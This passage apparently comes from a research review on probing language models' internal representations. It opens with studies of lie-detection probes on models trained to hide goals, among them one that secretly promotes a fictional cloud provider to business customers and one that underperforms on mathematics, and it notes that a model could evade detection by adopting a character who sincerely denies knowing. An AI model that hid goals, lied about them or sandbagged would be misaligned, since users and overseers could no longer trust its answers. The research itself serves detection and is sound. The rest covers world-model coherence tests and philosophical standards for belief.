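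The lies and the honest denials are responses to different questions, so the detector may succeed partly by telling the questions apart. Even if it doesn't, it could succeed without detecting any intent to deceive. A model that knows the answer and says it doesn't is lying by definition, so the detector only needs to combine a signal that the model knows the answer with the words of the denial.

*Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) reports the best results so far, obtained with a much larger training set of 163,016 conversations. Most of these contain an answer, a follow-up question such as "Did you answer accurately?", and a true or false reply. Anyone can label the false replies from the text alone. Nearly all the replies came from other models or the researchers, so the probes learned mostly from falsehoods that the model under study was given as input and did not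 generate itself.

The probes nevertheless detected lies that the text does not reveal. In one comparison, two versions of Qwen gave the same denial of having a hidden goal, but only one had been trained to pursue it. A probe distinguished the lies from the honest denials with an AUROC of 0.995. The researchers also tested eight such models, comparing each model's denials of its own goal with its denials of goals it did not have. The AUROC was at least 0.90 for five models, 0.81 and 0.83 for two, and 0.63 for one that underperforms on mathematics. Seven of the eight came from Cooney and colleagues, whose own probes had done much worse.

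This suggests that a model encodes its own falsehoods and those it reads in overlapping ways, as it would if it reused what it had learned about others. But the probe in this test was a small transformer that took input from several layers and many tokens, so the information may not be linearly decodable. The researchers got a similar median AUROC without a probe (0.913, against 0.908 with it) by asking the model whether the answer was truthful and comparing the probabilities it gave to admitting and denying the lie. The information therefore affects the model's output probabilities.

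Hollinsworth and colleagues trained one of the eight models to promote a fictional cloud provider, but only to business customers. A probe detected 94% of the model's false denials to those customers, at a 2% false-alarm rate, but only 2% of the same denials to customers on the free plan, with whom the model behaves normally. The researchers suggest that the character the model adopts for free users may, in a sense, believe that it has no hidden goal. Al Zami and colleagues raise the related possibility that a model could deceive its user by switching to a character who sincerely doesn't know the answer.

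## Representing a property and representing it fully

A model can represent a hidden property well in some respects and poorly in others. For example, a probe might detect a model's false denials to business customers but miss the same denials to free users, so there is no simple yes or no answer to whether the model represents its own deception. Five tests cover the respects that have caused the most trouble in experiments. Each is a matter of degree, and a model that represents a property fully would do well on all five.

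### Five tests

The table uses the example of whether someone paid for a product review.

| Test | Measurement | How a model could fail only this test |
|---|---|---|
| Precision: is the encoded belief close to an ideal reader's? | Probe accuracy compared with the Bayes ceiling, or the average divergence from the ideal posterior | It registers only the most obvious clues and treats all other reviews as equally doubtful |
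| Scope: does it cover all topics, languages and formats? | The lowest score when a probe trained on some kinds of text reads the others | It works perfectly on English book reviews and not at all on Korean ones |
| Separation from proxies: is it payment or something that goes with payment? | Accuracy on reviews where payment and the proxy disagree | It tracks enthusiasm, which almost always accompanies payment |
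| Coherence: do related judgements fit together? | How often they contradict each other | It encodes a 90% chance that the shop paid for a review and a 60% chance that nobody did |
| Use: does the output depend on it? | The effect of changing the activations, divided by the effect of the same change on an ideal predictor | A probe reads payment perfectly, but changing what it reads never affects the text |

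To measure how precisely a model represents a property, researchers need to compare it with an ideal reader. They can do this only when they know how the text was produced, as with the planted variable that a regression read at three-quarters of its ceiling. Accuracy alone can miss errors in the probability a model encodes. Suppose the ideal posterior for "unpaid" is 80% and a model encodes 99%. Both lead to the same guess, so they are equally accurate. But if the next token revealed the answer, using 99% would add 0.62 bits to the expected loss.

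The lowest score among the languages is more informative about scope than the average, which can be high even if the probe fails completely on one language. But a low score may only mean that the language needs a new probe, as with the probe moved to another review website.

### A proxy that is right 98% of the time

Urgency could stand in for spam in a predictor. Suppose half the messages in a collection are spam, and urgency matches spam in 98% of messages:

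| | Urgent | Calm |
|---|---|---|
| Spam | 49% | 1% |
| Ordinary | 1% | 49% |

Suppose also that each message ends with a moderator's tag, "removed" for spam and "kept" for everything else. A predictor that identifies spam perfectly reduces its loss on the tag by one bit. A predictor that tracks only urgency gives a 98% probability to "removed" when the message is urgent and to "kept" when it isn't. Its loss on the tag is 0.03 bits when urgency and spam agree and 5.64 bits when they don't, or 0.14 bits on average.

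The proxy is wrong in only 2% of messages, but it can lose more than 2% of the property's value. Accuracy falls from 100% to 98%, but the training loss penalises confident mistakes heavily, so the proxy loses 14% of the bit. If spam only slightly shifts the odds of later words, the proxy keeps a share of the value equal to its squared correlation with spam, here 0.96², and so loses about 8%.

Learning to recognise spam lowers the loss only slightly if the network already tracks urgency. If recognising spam on its own lowered the average loss by 0.0015 bits per token, a network that already tracked urgency would reduce its loss by only a further 0.0001 to 0.0002 bits per token. A network with limited capacity might never learn to distinguish the two.

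Agreement of 98% means much less when the property is rare. If only 2% of messages were spam, treating every message as ordinary would be right 98% of the time without identifying any spam.

Suppose a researcher trains a probe to detect spam from the activations of a network that encodes only urgency. The probe can detect only urgency, so it scores about 98% on new messages from the same collection and misclassifies every message that is urgent but not spam, or spam but not urgent. In a test set of 1,000 messages, it would make about 20 of these errors, which the researcher could easily dismiss as noise.

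The researcher needs a test set with equal numbers of all four combinations, and should report the accuracy on each one separately. The urgency probe would score 100% on urgent spam and calm ordinary messages, 0% on calm spam and urgent ordinary messages, and 50% overall. A probe that detected spam itself would do well on all four. If urgency and spam disagree in 2% of messages, finding 200 such messages by random sampling would mean labelling about 10,000, so it is usually easier to write them or search for them.

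Training a second probe on the balanced set shows whether the failure comes from the network or the first probe. If the second probe also stays at 50%, spam is not linearly decodable from these activations. If it does well, the network encodes both properties and the first probe relied on the easier one.

*Falsehood and Impossibility Are Different Directions in an AI's Representation of Language* (2026) takes similar care with a probe that separates coherent statements from incoherent ones. The training and test data never contain versions of the same statement, so the probe can't succeed by recognising a statement it saw in training with different wording. Its balanced accuracy reached 0.79, while classifiers that used only the text's length, words or characters scored between 0.49 and 0.54. This rules out those three cues as the explanation, but the probe could still rely on others that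 weren't tested.

A balanced set is harder to build for truth. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) point out in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* that researchers need settled, unambiguous facts to test a truth probe. On such facts, "true" coincides with "true and easy to verify online" and with "true and believed by most Westerners". Common misconceptions separate truth from popular belief, but encyclopedias correct most of them, so they don't separate truth from what reference works assert. An artificial world in which most documents are wrong about some facts, and a few records reveal the truth, would separate truth from both.

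### Good directions from an incoherent map

Coherence matters when a property has many consequences that should all agree. The clearest test so far used a street map, where agreement is unambiguous. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, took the start and end points of taxi rides in Manhattan and generated routes between them. Each training sequence gave the two points, then the directions, such as north or east. The researchers trained transformers to predict the next direction without showing them the map, which has 4,580 intersections.

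One model learned from shortest routes, another from shortest routes on maps with slightly altered street lengths, and a third from random routes. The researchers checked whether each model accepted the same continuations after two different routes that reached the same intersection and had the same destination. They also forced detours by replacing some of each model's turns with other legal ones.

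| Training routes | Next turn is legal | Linear probe finds the current intersection | Treats two routes to the same place alike (1 is perfect) | Valid journeys when 10% of turns are detours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | almost 100% | 91% | 0.10 | 8% |
| Shortest, altered lengths | almost 100% | 92% | 0.05 | 3% |
| Random | almost 100% | 99% | 0.50 | 100% |

By the first two measures, all three models seem to represent the city well. But when the researchers reconstructed a map from the random-route model's directions, it contained streets with physically impossible orientations and flyovers that don't exist. A few errors in an otherwise correct map could not explain this, because when they added random errors at the same rate to directions from the real map, the reconstructed map was much closer to Manhattan.

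A simple game shows how a program can make nearly perfect predictions with very little information. Two players drop discs into a grid with seven columns and 1,000 rows until it is full, and a move is illegal only if its column is full. A program that always gives each column a probability of one in seven has no information about the board, yet its moves are legal in more than 99% of positions. Vafa and colleagues prove that a model recovers all the rules if the next tokens it allows are always exactly the legal ones. The proof doesn't cover a model that is only almost right, and the theorems about belief states have a similar limit.

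The study's measure of whether a model can tell two places apart is somewhat harsh on the two models trained on shortest routes. Their training data never included a legal turn in the wrong direction, so a good predictor should give such turns almost no probability, but the measure penalizes the models for this. The model trained on random routes is a fairer test. It told different places apart almost perfectly and still found valid routes in 97% of journeys when half its turns were detours. The model was still incoherent, but this did little harm on this task.

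The result also depended on the training data in Othello. A model trained on championship games failed to recognise most pairs of openings that lead to the same board, while one trained on artificially generated games did well, although both predicted legal moves. Ordinary text is probably more like the championship games, because people choose their words for a purpose and many possible combinations never occur.

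The researchers also tested eight language models, all from 2024 or earlier, on puzzles about three people in three seats. GPT-4 solved every puzzle whose clues allowed only one seating. But when two different sets of clues allowed the same seatings, it often gave different answers about which further clues were possible. It scored 0.21 on this test, where 1 is perfect, and the best model scored 0.53.

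When a test has right answers, a model may look inconsistent only because it can't solve the task. To avoid this problem, Tsujimura, Rikters and colleagues, in *Assessing the Belief Consistency of Large Language Models*, use multiple-choice questions in which every option is correct, and check whether a model's belief stays consistent as the text continues.

### Which assumptions carry over to new tasks

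In 2025, Vafa and colleagues tested how a trained model generalises from a few examples of a new task, in cases including planetary orbits and Othello. For Othello, they gave every board position a random label, 0 or 1, trained the model further on a small sample of labelled games, and looked at its answers for other games. They repeated this with many random labellings. If a model organises games by board position, it should give the same answer for two games that reach the same board, and often different answers for games that reach different boards.

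Both scores run from 0 for an uninformative model to 1 for a perfect one. The transformer trained on Othello moves scored 0.70 for treating identical boards alike and 0.62 for telling different boards apart. A transformer with no previous training scored 0.71 and 0.84. Learning to predict moves improved the first score in four other types of network, but it lowered the second score in all five types, including the transformer.

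The networks mainly confused boards that allow the same next moves. When the researchers trained one to output the whole board, it often produced a board with some squares wrong but exactly the right set of legal moves.

Later work by Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn partly qualifies this result. Using probes on an Othello network, they could also recover the states of squares that didn't affect the next move. A network can therefore contain information about the board that it doesn't use when it learns a new task.

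*Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* compares such networks to Ptolemy's astronomy, which predicted the sky well but implied that the Moon was sometimes twice as close to Earth as at other times. The paper attributes the networks' flaws to the transformer's ability to look up earlier tokens. It adds a training loss as a remedy, but this made the taxi models only slightly more consistent about routes to the same junction, so either the lookup ability is only part of the problem or the remedy is weak.

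### Encoded but no longer used

A model can also pass every test of what it encodes and still fail the test of use. In their paper of October 2026, Li and colleagues measured this in the small networks that they had trained further to base their answers on only one of two hidden variables. For the other, unneeded variable, they compared three quantities with their values before the further training:

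- $R$, how well a linear probe can read the variable.
- $U$, how much the answer changes between two sequences that differ only in the evidence about that variable.
- $A$, the variable's share of the variation in the activations.

If $R$ falls, the network has erased the information. If $R$ stays high but $U$ falls, the information is still there, but the answer no longer depends on it. The paper calls this rerouting. If only $A$ falls, the network has rescaled the information, so it takes up less of the variation but still affects the answer.

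The table shows the results for transformers. It reports $R$ separately for the part of the variable that affects the next token and the part that affects only later tokens. A value of 1 means no change.

| Further training | $R$, next token | $R$, later tokens only | $U$ | $A$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward, with a penalty for leaving the original model | 0.98–1.00 | 0.85–0.92 | 0.78–0.92 | 0.13–0.18 |
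| Reward alone | 0.97 | 0.77–0.81 | 0.53–0.67 | 0.07–0.10 |
| Example answers | 0.96–0.98 | 0.59–0.75 | 0.15–0.22 | 0.03–0.13 |
| Example answers, with long and strong weight decay | 0.90 | 0.001 | 0.06 | 0.002 |

The penalty in the first row matters because of how it combines with the reward. If $\pi_0(a \mid h)$ is the original model's probability of answer $a$ after text $h$, $q(a,h)$ is the expected reward and $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty, the best policy is

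$$\pi(a \mid h) \propto \pi_0(a \mid h)\; e^{q(a,h)/\beta}$$

When two answers earn the same expected reward, the exponential factor is the same for both and cancels from the ratio of their probabilities. That ratio is therefore the same in the new model as in the original, so if it depended on the unneeded variable before, it still does. Training on example answers doesn't guarantee this, because the examples also reflect how their writers chose among equally good answers.

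You can't tell from the reward alone which of these has happened. A network trained with a strong penalty and another trained on example answers got almost the same reward, 0.691 and 0.693. The first network's answers depended on the unneeded variable as much as before ($U = 1.00$), while the second's hardly did ($U = 0.15$). Li and colleagues note that most current recipes for this kind of reinforcement learning leave out the penalty.

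A fall in $A$ also doesn't mean that information has been lost. In 153 of the 172 networks where $A$ fell below a tenth of its original value, $R$ stayed at 0.9 or more. When the researchers shrank the variable's part of the activations tenfold and adjusted the next layer to compensate, neither the probe's score nor the answers changed.

The less variance the variable had, the more steps a new linear readout needed to learn it (a rank correlation of −0.93). Once the variance had fallen two-hundredfold, the readout learned no faster than on an untrained network, though a full regression still reached an $R^2$ of 0.93. This may also explain the 2025 Othello results, since a model that fails to use board positions after a few examples may encode them faintly instead of lacking them. Nobody has measured this in the networks that Vafa and colleagues trained.

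With the penalty, further training rotated the unneeded variable's directions in the activations by 20 to 77 degrees. A probe fitted before this training no longer worked, but a newly fitted one did.

In two Qwen language models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, the penalty had the same effect. The models read an artificial stream of letters, and the reward depended only on which group the next letter belonged to. With the penalty, their preferences within a group eventually returned to those of the original model. Without it, the preferences became ten to twenty times stronger, whereas the small transformers had settled on one letter per group regardless of the evidence. Li and colleagues could not explain why the two kinds of model changed in opposite ways. They also haven't measured the size of these effects when developers train chatbots on ordinary tasks.

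### What philosophers require

Philosophers had proposed standards of this kind before most of these experiments. Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, sets three conditions for saying that activations represent a property:

1. **Information:** a probe can predict the property from the activations.
2. **Use:** the model uses that information for its task. To test this, a researcher reduces the information available to every plausible probe, leaves everything else unchanged, and checks whether the output gets worse.
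3. **Misrepresentation:** the activations can be wrong about the property, and when they are, the model treats the input as if it had the wrong value.

One of Harding's examples is a sentence with a gap, "The man with the children ... at us". The language model BERT correctly gives "waves" a higher probability than "wave". If this is because it represents "man" as singular, removing the information about number should make the two verbs about equally likely. The third condition is meant to explain errors. Suppose that BERT wrongly classifies "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, and the proposed explanation is that it represented "waltzes" as a verb. That explanation makes sense only if BERT's activations can misrepresent a word's part of speech.

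The network that tracks urgency instead of spam shows why the phrase "leaves everything else unchanged" matters. A probe for spam predicts well, removing what the probe reads makes the predictions worse, and the network treats calm spam as ordinary mail. The network would therefore seem to meet all three conditions for representing spam. A researcher would discover the mistake only by thinking to hold urgency fixed.

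Herrmann and Levinstein ask when a model's internal state counts as a belief. They propose four standards, which a state can meet to different degrees: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. Uniformity means that the same way of reading the activations works across topics. They argue that accuracy and coherence are each too weak alone, partly because truth probes they had criticised earlier failed on negated sentences.

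| The five tests | Harding | Herrmann and Levinstein |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | Information | Accuracy |
| Scope | Relative to a chosen task | Uniformity |
| Separation from proxies | Part of testing use | No separate standard |
| Coherence | None | Coherence |
| Use | Use | Use |
| None | Misrepresentation | Unnecessary, since a truth value can always be wrong |

Accuracy and precision differ when the text leaves doubt. In the court files example, a witness who names someone to confirm the story is honest with probability 87.5%. A model that encodes exactly this figure is fully precise even when the witness is lying. Herrmann and Levinstein considered a similar standard, whether a belief is reasonable given the evidence, but judged it too hard to test on models trained on web text. They add that it might suit models trained on specially made data, where researchers can calculate the ideal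 posterior.

Philosophers also disagree about Harding's conditions. *Representation in large language models* (2025) drops the third, in part because a mostly inaccurate representation can still lead to reliable success at a particular task. It also objects to defining representation relative to a task, because this makes explanations less general. The test of scope supports this objection, since a model that represents deception only when sorting emails does not represent it fully.

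*Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points out that ordinary probes detect concepts, such as "cat", rather than propositions, such as "the cat sat on the mat". A probe for deception might therefore detect that a scene from *Othello* involves deceit without distinguishing "Iago is deceiving Othello" from "Othello is deceiving Iago", and only the first proposition helps to predict what Othello will say.

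Researchers have started applying these standards to real models. Mendozza and Søgaard (2026), in *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*, report that large models do well on accuracy, that steering along the probes' directions reliably changes the models' behaviour, and that coherence is moderate. Probes trained on diverse data found consistent directions across subjects. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) finds little exact coherence under the formal theory it tests, and argues for measuring how far models depart from that theory instead of expecting them to satisfy it.

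These standards fit emotions less well. *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) judges that the evidence is strongest for use, partial for coherence and not yet sufficient for uniformity. Accuracy has no direct counterpart, because nothing determines whether an emotion is correct in the way that facts determine whether a belief is.
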